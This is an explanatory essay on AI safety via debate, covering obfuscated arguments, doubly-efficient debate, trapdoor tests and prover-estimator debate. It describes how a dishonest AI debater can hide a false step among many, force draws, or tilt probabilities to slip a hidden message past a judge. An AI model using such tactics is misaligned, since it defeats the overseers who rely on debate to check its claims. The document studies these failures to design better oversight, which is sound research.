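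To refute one of these trees, a critic has to find a node that doesn't follow from those beneath it, or a dishonest answer that is plainly worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to do this except by checking every node. At each early fork, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

They also drew parts of honest trees for comparison, and these were large too. With less than half of each tree expanded, there were already about 30 nodes. The debaters hardly disagreed about the leaves. At most, one side gave a leaf a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. But if an argument needs 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%.

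A judge would need to be almost certain about a step to settle such disagreements. If Bob says 99.9% and Alice says 96%, a logarithmic score favours Bob only when the judge thinks the step is at least 98.9% likely to be correct. Barnes and Christiano estimated that judges would often need to be 99% sure or more, and thought this was probably too much to ask.

The honest tree for the icebergs had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. Its author expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on one particular node. The honest debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument to include gravity and the buoyancy of both the water and the air. The effect of the air had also confused neorich.

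### How much do these debates prove?

Barnes and Christiano reported that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But there were few questions, and the people who judged the flaws hard to find had spent more than a year looking for ways to break debate. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. She said on AXRP that the team had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". She thought this was not enough to convince other people, though she herself was pessimistic.

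Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, and they take this as a sign that debates may tend towards it in some settings. In the Bernoulli debate, Barnes did run into the problem without looking for it, but Barnes and Christiano built the published trees to demonstrate the tactic. The trees are good evidence that a skilled person can produce an obfuscated argument. They don't show how often debaters trained only to win would do so, or how often a fresh expert would catch them.

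How much the tactic helps a liar also depends on the rules. Barnes and Christiano found examples of it in free-text debates, but its benefit there was less clear because a liar could already use vague wording or distract the judge. The tactic matters more when the rules prevent those easier tricks. The danger may also be greater in debates between AIs than in human debates, since Barnes thought that AIs might be better than people at constructing these arguments.

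## Why can the judge not tell a hidden flaw from honest complexity?

Some true conclusions rest on long arguments that nobody can check in full. A dishonest critic can attack such an argument in the same words that an honest critic uses against an obfuscated one, so the judge hears almost the same debate in both cases. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that distinguishes obfuscated arguments from honest ones and couldn't find one. If judges could recognise obfuscated arguments, the problem would be minor, because they could reject them all without rejecting any true conclusions.

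### True conclusions with long arguments

Barnes and Christiano think that experts have good grounds for 90% confidence in far more answers than they could defend in a reasonable time with a written argument whose steps a layperson could check. Experts rely on concepts that a layperson lacks, and spelling out everything those concepts summarise can take a very long argument.

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran into a small version of this problem in an experiment with Roger Ebert's film reviews. Experts read a whole review, made a true or false claim about it, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. People who hadn't read the review each rated single steps of the argument. In one review, Ebert described at length how a decent woman put up with rudeness and cruelty until she snapped. No single sentence gave much evidence of the film's quality, but the passage as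 a whole was favourable. Under one scoring rule, Ought rejected 12 of the 24 true claims based on the raters' verdicts. In six of those cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a convincing small argument.

A longer argument can include more of the evidence, but it also has more places to go wrong. Many long arguments fail if any one step fails. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps, each step must be about 99.8% reliable for the conclusion to be 95% reliable. If each step is 99% reliable, the conclusion is only 74% reliable. Few judges could tell by looking at a step whether it is 99% or 99.8% reliable. To confirm from experience, with 95% confidence, that steps of a given kind are reliable enough, a judge would need to see about 1,750 of them in a row without a mistake.

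### Two debates that sound the same

Suppose Alice gives a conjunctive argument with 1,024 leaves for a false conclusion, and one leaf is false. Bob, who is honest, tells the judge that there is a mistake somewhere but that he can't say where. Alice replies that each step is very probably right and that Bob hasn't found anything wrong.

Now suppose that Alice's conclusion and all 1,024 leaves are true. Bob is dishonest, but he can still tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere and that he can't say where. Alice can give the same reply as before, and this time she is right.

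If both debaters present their own arguments, each can claim that the other's contains a hidden flaw that they can't find. This claim is weak against an argument as short as the proof that a primality test works, but it becomes more plausible as the honest argument gets longer.

The obfuscated argument differs from the honest one only in having one false leaf that neither debater can point to. If the judge checks a leaf, it will certainly be true in the honest argument and almost certainly true in the obfuscated one.

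### How much a clean check is worth

Suppose the judge initially thinks Alice's conclusion is 50% likely to be true and can check any leaf without error, but has time to check only 20. If one of the 1,024 leaves is false, 20 random checks will find it about 2% of the time. All of 1,000 sound arguments would therefore pass, as would about 980 of 1,000 arguments with one false leaf. Since 1,000 of the 1,980 arguments that pass are sound, finding no false leaf in 20 checks should raise the judge's belief from 50% to about 50.5%.

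| Leaves checked | Chance of finding the false leaf | Belief after a clean check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 52.6% |
| 512 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 911 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

To become 90% confident, the judge has to check almost nine-tenths of the tree, which is the work that following one path was meant to avoid.

Choosing the leaves more cleverly doesn't help much. Li and colleagues proved a limit that holds even if the judge can see the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help and can question Alice freely. The limit assumes that the judge can learn whether a leaf is true only by settling it directly. Under that assumption, for any method that uses 20 checks, a flaw can be hidden in a sound 1,024-leaf argument so that the judge's chance of accepting it changes by at most 20/1,024, or about 2%, the same as with random checks.

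Real judges also make mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, 20 checks of a sound argument will produce at least one false alarm about 18% of the time. Checking all 1,024 leaves would produce about ten false alarms in a sound argument, and about the same number in a flawed one, plus the real flaw. The judge could recheck the rejected leaves, but this helps only if the mistakes were careless, because a judge who misunderstands a concept will probably make the same mistake again.

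### An author who expects mistakes

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) described an author who believes every statement in their new book. Because readers have found errors in the author's earlier books, the author also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. These beliefs all seem reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively concluded that each belief is rational but the whole set is not.

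When Bob faces an obfuscated argument, he is in a similar position to the author in Makinson's example, although Makinson was writing about books and did not make the comparison with debate. Bob thinks that each step is probably true, but that at least one is false because he knows the conclusion is false. The author expects an error because of past experience.

Like a preface writer, a dishonest Bob can truthfully say that long arguments usually contain mistakes. This is reasonable to say about almost any long argument, so it doesn't show the judge that Bob is lying. The point also does more damage in a debate than in a preface, because one wrong step can invalidate a conjunctive argument, while a wrong date in a history book leaves most of the book intact.

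### Does the argument look contrived?

Alice builds an obfuscated argument to defend an answer she already has to give, so it doesn't reflect how anyone came to believe that answer. The judge can't use this to identify an obfuscated argument because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, honest arguments often don't reflect their authors' reasoning either. An expert who sees at a glance that a letter is forged has to convince a layperson with evidence from the ink, spelling and dates, which may have played no part in the expert's first judgement. The judge can't rely on length either, since the honest argument trees for the physics questions were also large.

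Experts may still find an obfuscated argument odd. On AXRP (2021), Barnes said that she might be suspicious of a complicated argument about forces in a mechanics problem, because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. Judges are therefore least able to notice an odd argument in unfamiliar subjects, where they most need the debaters' help.

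A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. This would work if the honest debater could explain what looked wrong. The reply was that she might only have a feeling, from doing many physics problems, that this approach makes things messy and another is cleaner. The other debater can say that her own experience suggests the opposite.

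In principle, the debaters could also argue about that experience. Bob could claim that arguments from energy worked better in both halves of the problems he has seen, and Alice could challenge one of the halves. Barnes considered this impractical because an AI that learns efficiently doesn't keep a record of which examples it learned from. The new debate could also become as large and hard to check as the original.

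Barnes hoped that a method called imitative generalisation would fill this gap by putting what an AI learns from data into a form that people can read and judge. In her example, people who know nothing about dog breeds get written instructions for labelling photographs. The method searches for instructions that lead people to the known labels and seem plausible to them in advance. If all the huskies in the labelled photographs are standing on snow, "call it a husky if there is snow" fits the data, but people would find a description of the dog more plausible. A judge with such a guide to physics could assess an expert's preference for one approach over another. But Barnes said in 2021 that her team had no version in mind that seemed likely to work.

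### When is a failed search evidence?

If Bob looks for a mistake and doesn't find one, how strongly this supports the argument depends on how likely he was to find a mistake if there was one. Suppose the judge is initially 50% confident that the argument is sound. If an honest and competent search would find an existing mistake 90% of the time, a failed search should raise the judge's confidence to 91%. If it would find one only 2% of the time, the judge's confidence should rise to just 50.5%.

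The judge therefore needs to know whether mistakes of this kind are easy to find. Barnes and Christiano note that even the honest debater may not know this, or may know it only from an intuition that is hard to pass on. In mathematics, finding a mistake can take years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

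*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to test whether Alice can settle the kind of claim she makes. Suppose she says that a large number has no factors in any of a long list of intervals. Bob chooses two primes, multiplies them to make a similar number, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about an interval that he knows contains a factor. If the copy says there is no factor there, Bob can prove it wrong by naming one. If the copy says it doesn't know, this suggests that Alice doesn't know about her own intervals either.

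The test works only if Bob can make problems that he knows the answers to and that the copy cannot tell from the ones in the debate. Whether he can depends on the puzzle. Some puzzles use a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the puzzle is to find an input that gives a certain output, Bob can choose the input first and compute the output from it. But in the puzzles that some digital currencies use, the rules fix the form of the output in advance, so Bob would have to solve the puzzle himself.

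A reader pointed out that even when Bob can make suitable problems, the copy might notice the difference and say that it doesn't know the answer, although Alice does know it in the real debate. To rule this out, the judge would need some assurance that the two problems were equally hard for Alice. The researchers replied that they didn't know how to state such a condition usefully.

The same discussion gave some reasons for optimism. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with factors but may often be difficult elsewhere, and judges might learn to recognise the subjects where it is easy. For a task such as finding the best product or plan, giving Bob more computing time will often let him find something better than Alice's answer, so the judge can check whether the result changes when one side gets more time. Factoring doesn't allow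 such gradual progress, because a search that hasn't yet found a factor may have produced little of use. It is still unclear how many practical questions resemble factoring in this respect.

### Trusting and distrusting judges

In July 2020, a few months before Barnes and Christiano published the problem, abramdemski (2020) asked in *How should AI debate be judged?* what judges should make of unchallenged statements. Christiano suggested that judges should assume each debater could have defended those statements in the time remaining. He added that even after training, the judge would know only that neither debater expected to gain much by challenging them. He said that what a judge could infer from this was an open research question, and he hoped that longer debates would justify stronger conclusions. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for this hope, because Alice can defend almost every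 step of an argument for a false conclusion.

A judge who trusts long arguments that pass a few checks will accept obfuscated ones too. Distrusting all such arguments preserves soundness, since liars lose, but sacrifices completeness, since honest debaters also lose when their true conclusions have no better support than a long, fragile argument.

An experiment could measure this by recording how judges' beliefs change when Alice defends true claims and when she defends false ones. Suppose the claims on both sides come with conjunctive arguments of 1,024 leaves, and each false claim has one false leaf. Every judge starts at 50%, makes 20 perfect checks and drops to 0% on finding a flaw. After a clean check, a trusting judge goes to 90%, a distrustful judge goes to 10%, and a judge who calculates correctly goes to 50.5%. Their average beliefs at the end would be:

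| Judge | Alice's claim is true | Alice's claim is false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90.0% | 88.2% | 1.8 points |
| Calculating | 50.5% | 49.5% | 1.0 point |
| Distrustful | 10.0% | 9.8% | 0.2 points |

The trusting judge moves 40 points towards true conclusions and about 38 towards false ones. The distrustful judge moves about 40 points away from both. In both cases, true conclusions have almost no advantage over false ones. Experimenters would need to test both true and false claims, because the distrustful judge would look excellent on false claims alone, as would the trusting judge on true ones. They would also need to report results for long, fragile arguments separately, because good results on easier questions could hide failures on these arguments.

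Ought faced a similar choice between rejecting true claims and accepting false ones, even with arguments that averaged about four steps. Several people rated each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. Under one rule, a step passed only if a rating near its lowest was above 23%, and Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Under another, the rating a quarter of the way up from the lowest had to be above 50%, and Ought accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones. Ought chose the first rule after seeing the data, so it might do worse on new claims. The false arguments were also not obfuscated, and many succeeded because raters didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

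The choice also affects what AIs learn. A trusting judge leads training to reward Alice for an obfuscated argument about as often as for an honest one, while a distrustful judge teaches her to avoid true answers that she can defend only with a fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the second drawback in prover-estimator debate. Their protocol cannot distinguish true conclusions from false ones when small errors in the subclaims could overturn them, so it rejects both. Li and colleagues defend this kind of caution because they think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on imprecise human judgement at every step and yet collapses if one piece of evidence changes.

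That advice is reasonable when a question can be left open, but Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot rest on arguments small or robust enough to check. A judge who rejects the argument for a plan still has to decide what to do, and may fall back on a worse plan that is easier to justify.

Judges could also decline to rule. In 2023, Anthropic described a form of debate that could end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, partly to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments. The judge then doesn't have to guess, but a dishonest debater who can't win may settle for a draw. On AXRP, Barnes said that her team worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because debates that always end in draws are useless.

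### Amplification without an opponent

In iterated amplification, another training method that Christiano worked on, a person also divides a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the combined answer directly, and use copies of it to answer the subquestions in the next round. It has no opponent and no judge choosing between two sides.

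The method can still go wrong if the AI cannot answer the subquestions. Suppose a claim is true only if the answer to each of 1,024 subquestions is "yes". The AI thinks "yes" is 99.9% likely to be right for each one, so it answers "yes" to all of them. If it is wrong about even one, the combined answer is wrong. The AI may already have known the correct answer by a quicker route, but the training would teach its successor the wrong one.

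This can happen without deception, since a person may choose such a set of subquestions by accident. In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, Rohin agreed that amplification would then reach the wrong answer. He wasn't sure how often this would happen in practice, and thought that existing techniques for making AI systems robust might help. Christiano had also written in 2020 that asking what a judge may infer from a debate of limited length was very similar to asking when amplification gives good answers.

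A reply to a reader of Barnes and Christiano described a difficulty in amplification that judges also face in debate. A set of subquestions that leads to the right answer can look just like one that leads to the wrong answer, and it isn't always possible to tell them apart without unpacking the whole tree of subquestions.

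## Does it help to write the whole argument out?

Alice can hide a flaw among 1,024 leaves because the rules never make her write most of them. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making her write out the whole argument first. Bob then points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. They call this doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge need to do only a reasonable amount of work.

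*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses long documents such as laws and contracts, in which a single misplaced comma has cost governments and companies millions. It gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted laws containing a few phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who sponsored and passed the laws didn't notice those phrases. Having lawyers read every line of every draft an AI produces in training would cost far too much, but a second AI with the same legal skill could read the draft and point to the phrase that matters.

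### One step out of a million

In the formal version, the debaters follow an agreed program, and the argument is a record of running it. Some steps are routine, such as adding two numbers. Others call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a clause is ambiguous. The debate has three moves:

1. Alice writes down all *T* steps. Where the program calls for human judgement, she writes what she predicts a person would say.
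2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on, and asks a person at most one question to check it.

Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest side can always win this game, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than the *T* steps needed to answer the question without having to convince anyone. The debate needs only one human judgement, however long the record is.

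The logarithm appears because longer records need longer addresses. Naming one position among a million takes about 20 bits, and one among a billion takes about 30. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted what the judge reads for a computation made of two-input logic gates. With 2<sup>20</sup> gates (about a million), the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more for that gate's inputs and output.

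Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime, and the agreed program divides it by every whole number from 2 to 92, the last one below its square root. She has to write down 91 remainders. Since 8,633 = 89 × 97, the remainder for 89 is 0, so she has to write a false one to defend her claim. Bob does the same 91 divisions and points to the first line where his record differs from hers. The judge does that one division and rules for Bob. An obfuscated argument needs either steps that Bob can't check or too many steps for him to check them all, so Alice can't hide her error here.

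Bob's ability to redo the work protects him more than the writing does. In another version of the protocol, the debaters keep halving the computation until one step is left. This version follows a single path, as recursive debate does, but Bob never has to guess because he can run each half himself.

For RSA-2048, the record of divisions would have more than 10<sup>308</sup> lines, so Alice can't write it out. An honest debater who says the number is composite can still write out the Miller-Rabin test.

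### Does caffeine help students learn?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for combining the existing studies:

- Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
- Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws.
- Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
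- Combine the results with a statistical model that allows the effect to differ between studies, and look for the causes of those differences.

Alice carries out the plan and quotes from each study to justify keeping it or leaving it out. If the search finds 400 studies, a person checking her work would have to decide whether each one is clearly flawed. In the debate, Bob goes through the studies instead. If Alice has left out a sound trial because it found no effect, he points to that decision, and people have to judge only that one.

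Alice can propose the plan instead of the researcher. She also gives a justification for it, and the program starts by checking that justification. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this case may matter most for safety, because it covers an AI that proposes a plan and argues at length that the plan will work.

During training, Alice and Bob use their own predictions of what people would say, so only the judge's question takes up human time. After training, the debate still runs, but without people, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

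### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study is clearly flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this as picking a person at random and asking for their opinion, so Alice has to predict the probability that this person would call the study clearly flawed. If she says 75% and Bob objects, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

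If Bob doesn't object, the record still needs a definite answer before it can continue, and Alice would like to choose the one that suits her. To prevent this, each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.62 and 0.81 add to 1.43, which gives 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the recorded answer is "flawed". The result is random as long as at least one side picks its number at random.

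Alice could still misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice, and over many steps these errors might change the conclusion. The theorem therefore applies only to *K*-Lipschitz programs, in which changing the probability of each human answer by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most *K* × δ.

Suppose a program collects 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the program reports the share of people who said yes, these errors shift the expected result by at most 0.1 percentage points. If it reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even, a single error flips the result, and the program is right only about 57% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for a result that fragile.

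For *K*-Lipschitz programs, the honest debater's work grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>*T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. The majority verdict of 101 such debates would be right about 98% of the time. The researchers also wrote a version of this proof in Lean, so a computer has checked it.

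The number of human judgements no longer depends on the length of the argument, but it is still large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step, and Alice's estimate has to be within about 0.17 percentage points of the result. A more careful proof might show that fewer answers are enough, but even an ordinary poll would need about 260,000 answers to measure a share near 75% that precisely.

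The Lipschitz condition also matters for long conjunctive arguments, where obfuscation does the most harm. If an argument has 1,024 steps that almost everyone would accept, and the chance of accepting each one falls by 0.01 percentage points, the chance that all 1,024 pass falls by almost 10 points, so *K* is about 1,000. *K*<sup>2</sup> is then about a million, and asking people about every step would take fewer human judgements than the protocol. The protocol saves human judgements only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*, which is 32 for 1,024 steps.

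A dishonest Alice can also use the errors that the protocol tolerates to convey a hidden message, without defending anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe and also wants to suggest that poor maintenance is to blame. She can tilt each of her probabilities slightly in that direction. With *K* = 1, tilts below about 0.04 percentage points hardly affect her chance of winning. But the information they convey about the hidden message grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it becomes substantial in a long enough record.

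Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge Alice's average error over her most recent steps. Averaging over 100 steps would expose tilts about ten times smaller than checking a single step would, though the judge would have more to check.

### Could the judge manage without Bob?

Computer-checked mathematics already works by writing everything out. Alpöge's Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis needed no opponent to search for a flaw. Li and colleagues count such automatic checks, along with automated software tests, among the main causes of recent progress in AI, but add that they are hard to design for tasks with subjective or vague descriptions. Doubly-efficient debate applies the idea of writing everything out to arguments in which some steps need a person's judgement. A person can't check millions of lines, so Bob searches them for a mistake.

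In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two AIs with equal abilities and the right incentives, at least one of which tells the truth. They prove that one AI without an opponent is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The judge can then check answers at random. Suppose a computation uses 100,000 human answers, and changing its result would take more than 1,000 wrong ones. If Alice's result is false, 300 random checks will find a wrong answer about 95% of the time. The rest of the protocol makes sure that she asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

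Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that this can't work for every computation. They explain that if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer unless the opponent, Bob, points out the wrong one, in which case the judge checks only that one.

The objection about equal abilities is weaker against doubly-efficient debate than against earlier versions. Bob needs only enough computing power to redo Alice's *T* steps, even if she has more. But he does have to predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if his predictions are only roughly right, or if people themselves answer some of the questions wrongly.

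### How much can a debater write?

All this requires an argument short enough for an AI to write in full. Barnes and Christiano described this limit in 2020. A reader of their post suggested that each debater write a detailed argument in language the judge understands, so that the other could quote and challenge passages from it. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debates would probably run in practice, but that it would cover only questions on which the debaters can write down the whole argument.

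Barnes and Christiano express the limit with a complexity class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin can find any proof that exists. Arthur has only polynomial time to check it, but he can toss coins to decide what to check. A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if Merlin can write a proof that convinces Arthur with probability above 2/3 when the answer is yes, but any proof he writes has a probability below 1/3 of convincing Arthur when the answer is no. MA is much like NP, except that the checker may use chance and occasionally make a mistake.

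Barnes and Christiano wrote that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, meaning those for which one debater could write out the full argument and the other could check all of it. They had hoped for PSPACE, where the full argument can be exponentially long and the debaters write only the part in dispute.

Doubly-efficient debate stays within this limit. It saves people a great deal of work, since they judge one step instead of thousands, but the debaters still have to produce and check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorems cover only computations that a person could have verified by reading the whole record.

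One could reply that this covers nearly everything, because human judgement and AI reasoning are both kinds of computation. Under the widely held extended Church-Turing thesis, any computation can imitate any other with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. An AI's reasoning should then have a version that people can judge and that is only polynomially longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* answers that this version can still be hopelessly long. If *n* steps for the AI become *n*<sup>100</sup> steps for a person, ten steps become 10<sup>100</sup>.

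### Shortcuts bring the problem back

To study such cases, that post adds a second oracle to its model. The first, *H*, is the human-judgement oracle. The second, *D*, represents the shortcuts the debaters have learned. It can answer every question that *H* can and some that *H* can't. Both can answer "I don't know". In principle, a debater can unpack any answer from *D* into steps that people can judge, but this may take a lot of work.

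Suppose Alice can settle a question in 1,000 steps, each of which uses a shortcut, and each shortcut unpacks into 1,000 steps that people can judge. The full argument for a human reader has a million steps. A debate with two levels appears to avoid writing them:

1. Alice writes her 1,000 steps with shortcuts.
2. Bob points to one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice unpacks that step into 1,000 steps that people can judge.
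4. Bob points to one of these.
5. The judge checks it.

Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. In general, she writes 2*t* steps instead of *t*<sup>2</sup>. More levels would save even more, so with five levels of 1,000 steps each, she would write 5,000 steps instead of 10<sup>15</sup>.

The plan fails at Bob's first choice. Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with questions that *D* answers with "I don't know", and write "yes" or "no" anyway. Suppose exactly one of her answers is wrong. Bob knows that her conclusion is false, but he has the same shortcuts she does, so he can't tell which answer to attack. To be sure of finding the wrong one, he has to unpack all 1,000 steps, which takes a million steps again.

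Alice couldn't do this in the debate with one level, where a person could answer every question in the record and Bob could predict the answers. But in the false proof that RSA-2048 is prime, she writes that *D* finds no factor in any interval, although *D* can't determine whether an interval contains one.

### Questions with a planted answer

Alice's record implies that she can answer every question in it. To let Bob challenge this, the researchers tried adding to the protocol the test in which he asks a fresh copy of Alice a question whose answer he secretly knows. They call such a question a trapdoor. Bob may use the test at his first choice, instead of attacking a step. If the copy fails, he may continue the debate on his own question, where he can prove that he is right. If the copy answers correctly, he must attack one of Alice's original steps.

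With factoring, Bob can plant an answer by multiplying two primes. If the copy could answer such questions reliably, Bob could too, because he has the same shortcuts. He could then find the false interval in Alice's argument himself and would not need the test.

He has to choose his primes carefully. If their size were unusual, the copy could recognise the test and admit ignorance only on the test.

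A small change to a hash function puzzle can stop Bob from planting an answer. Suppose a hash function *h* turns two strings of *n* bits, *x* and *w*, into one string of *n* bits. If the puzzle is to find a *w* for which *h*(*x*, *w*) equals a given *y*, Bob can pick *x* and *w* at random and compute *y* from them. Nobody who hasn't seen *w* can tell this *y* from a random string. If the output has to be all zeros instead, Bob would have to try inputs until one worked, which would take around 10<sup>77</sup> attempts for *n* = 256. If Alice builds her argument from questions about this second puzzle, Bob can't test her.

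The researchers suggest that Bob needs some freedom to adjust the problem to fit the answer. People plant solutions in other hard puzzles this way. For example, they can hide a group of mutual acquaintances in a large network by picking some people and adding the missing links between them.

They also looked for a general condition that would always give Bob this freedom. Suppose debates involved only kinds of problem whose opposites come up about as often. Bob could then take any problem and check any candidate solution. He would ask for something that passes the check if the candidate passed, or something that fails if it didn't, so he would always know an answer.

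The opposite of an easy problem can be very hard. A computer can quickly determine whether a network has a route between two points no longer than a given length. The opposite problem is to find a route that is longer than that length and never visits the same point twice. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The condition would therefore require debaters to solve problems they probably can't solve.

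Even where Bob can plant answers, the copy can still say "I don't know". The copy may honestly not know the factors of Bob's number, but this doesn't show that Alice doesn't know the factors of the number in the debate, since she may have made it by multiplying two secret primes.

The researchers had no useful way to state when two problems are equally hard for her, so they couldn't make the protocol work. They added that they knew of a different protocol with better properties and would publish it soon.

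## Can the honest side win by saying how likely each step is to be wrong?

In the original form of debate, Bob loses if he can't point to a mistake, even when he knows that Alice's argument contains one. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which Bob only has to say how probable each of Alice's subclaims is, and Alice has to find the errors in his estimates. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Bob can spread his doubt over all the subclaims, and Alice can't tell where he has doubted too much or too little.

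They compare this to reviewing a software change that puts all the code for a task into one enormous function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer who wrote it probably doesn't know either. The reviewer can still give sensible odds that each part contains a bug.

### The rules

Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the answer is yes, and Alice says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. The debate then goes through several rounds:

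1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. This subclaim becomes the current claim.

When the current claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true.

The scoring has changed somewhat since the first version. In the later one, Alice can earn points at three stages:

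- At the start, a random draw turns Bob's estimate into a yes or a no. An estimate of 80% gives "yes" 80% of the time. Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
- In each round, the rules compare Bob's estimate for the current claim with what his estimates for its subclaims imply. If he gave the claim 40% and the subclaims imply 70%, the gap is 0.3. Alice gains 0.3 times the round's stake if she said that 40% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. She gets nothing if she said it was about right.
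- At the end, the judge's ruling replaces the estimates for the subclaims. If the judge accepts a claim to which Bob gave 40%, the gap is 0.6.

Another random draw makes the comparison in each round, so Alice receives these amounts only on average. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.

The last claim may refer to evidence that Alice has not yet produced. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate then supplies it, much as in cross-examination.

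### Four subclaims and one mistake

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into four subclaims that would together prove it. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. In a recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which one to challenge, so Alice would win three times out of four.

Here, Bob gives the claim itself a probability of 0. He then gives these estimates for the subclaims:

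- The first has a probability of 3/4.
- If the first is true, the second has a probability of 2/3.
- If the first two are true, the third has a probability of 1/2.
- If the first three are true, the fourth has a probability of 0.

The chance that all four are true is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 0 = 0. This equals Bob's estimate for the claim, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She also misses the reward at the start, because an estimate of 0 never produces the "yes" she is defending.

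Bob knows that there is only one mistake, so once one subclaim is false, he gives the later ones 100%. This makes his overall probability 75% for each of the four. Alice has to pick one, and the judge then settles it. With a stake of 1 in the last round, her possible scores are:

| Alice says that 75% is | If the subclaim is true (3 in 4) | If it is false (1 in 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too low | +1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
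| about right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| too high | −1/4 | +3/4 | 0 |

Alice's average score is zero whatever she says, and another round of splitting doesn't help her. If she divides each of the four subclaims into four more, one of the 16 leaves is false, so Bob gives each leaf a 15/16 chance of being true. The false leaf is under her chosen subclaim with probability 4/16, which is consistent with the 75% chance of being true that Bob gave that subclaim.

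As in the physics debates, Bob's estimates have to be conditional. If he treated the four subclaims as independent, 75% for each would imply a 32% chance that the claim is true, and Alice could gain by saying that his 0% was too low.

### Why Alice needs a stable argument

A dishonest Bob can use the same numbers against a true claim. Suppose all four subclaims are true, but Bob gives the claim 0% and each subclaim 75%, pretending that one of the four is false. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. But now she knows that every subclaim is true, so she can pick any of them, say that 75% is too low, and gain 1/4 when the judge rules.

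With 1,024 subclaims, Bob can give each one a probability of 1,023/1,024 and still imply that the claim is false. He is then wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point on any subclaim, and Alice gains only 1/1,024. This gain may be less than the reward his lie lost her at the start.

An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. For a number ρ (rho), a step from subclaims to a claim is ρ-stable if the claim's answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are related. In a stable argument, every step that the debate could reach is ρ-stable.

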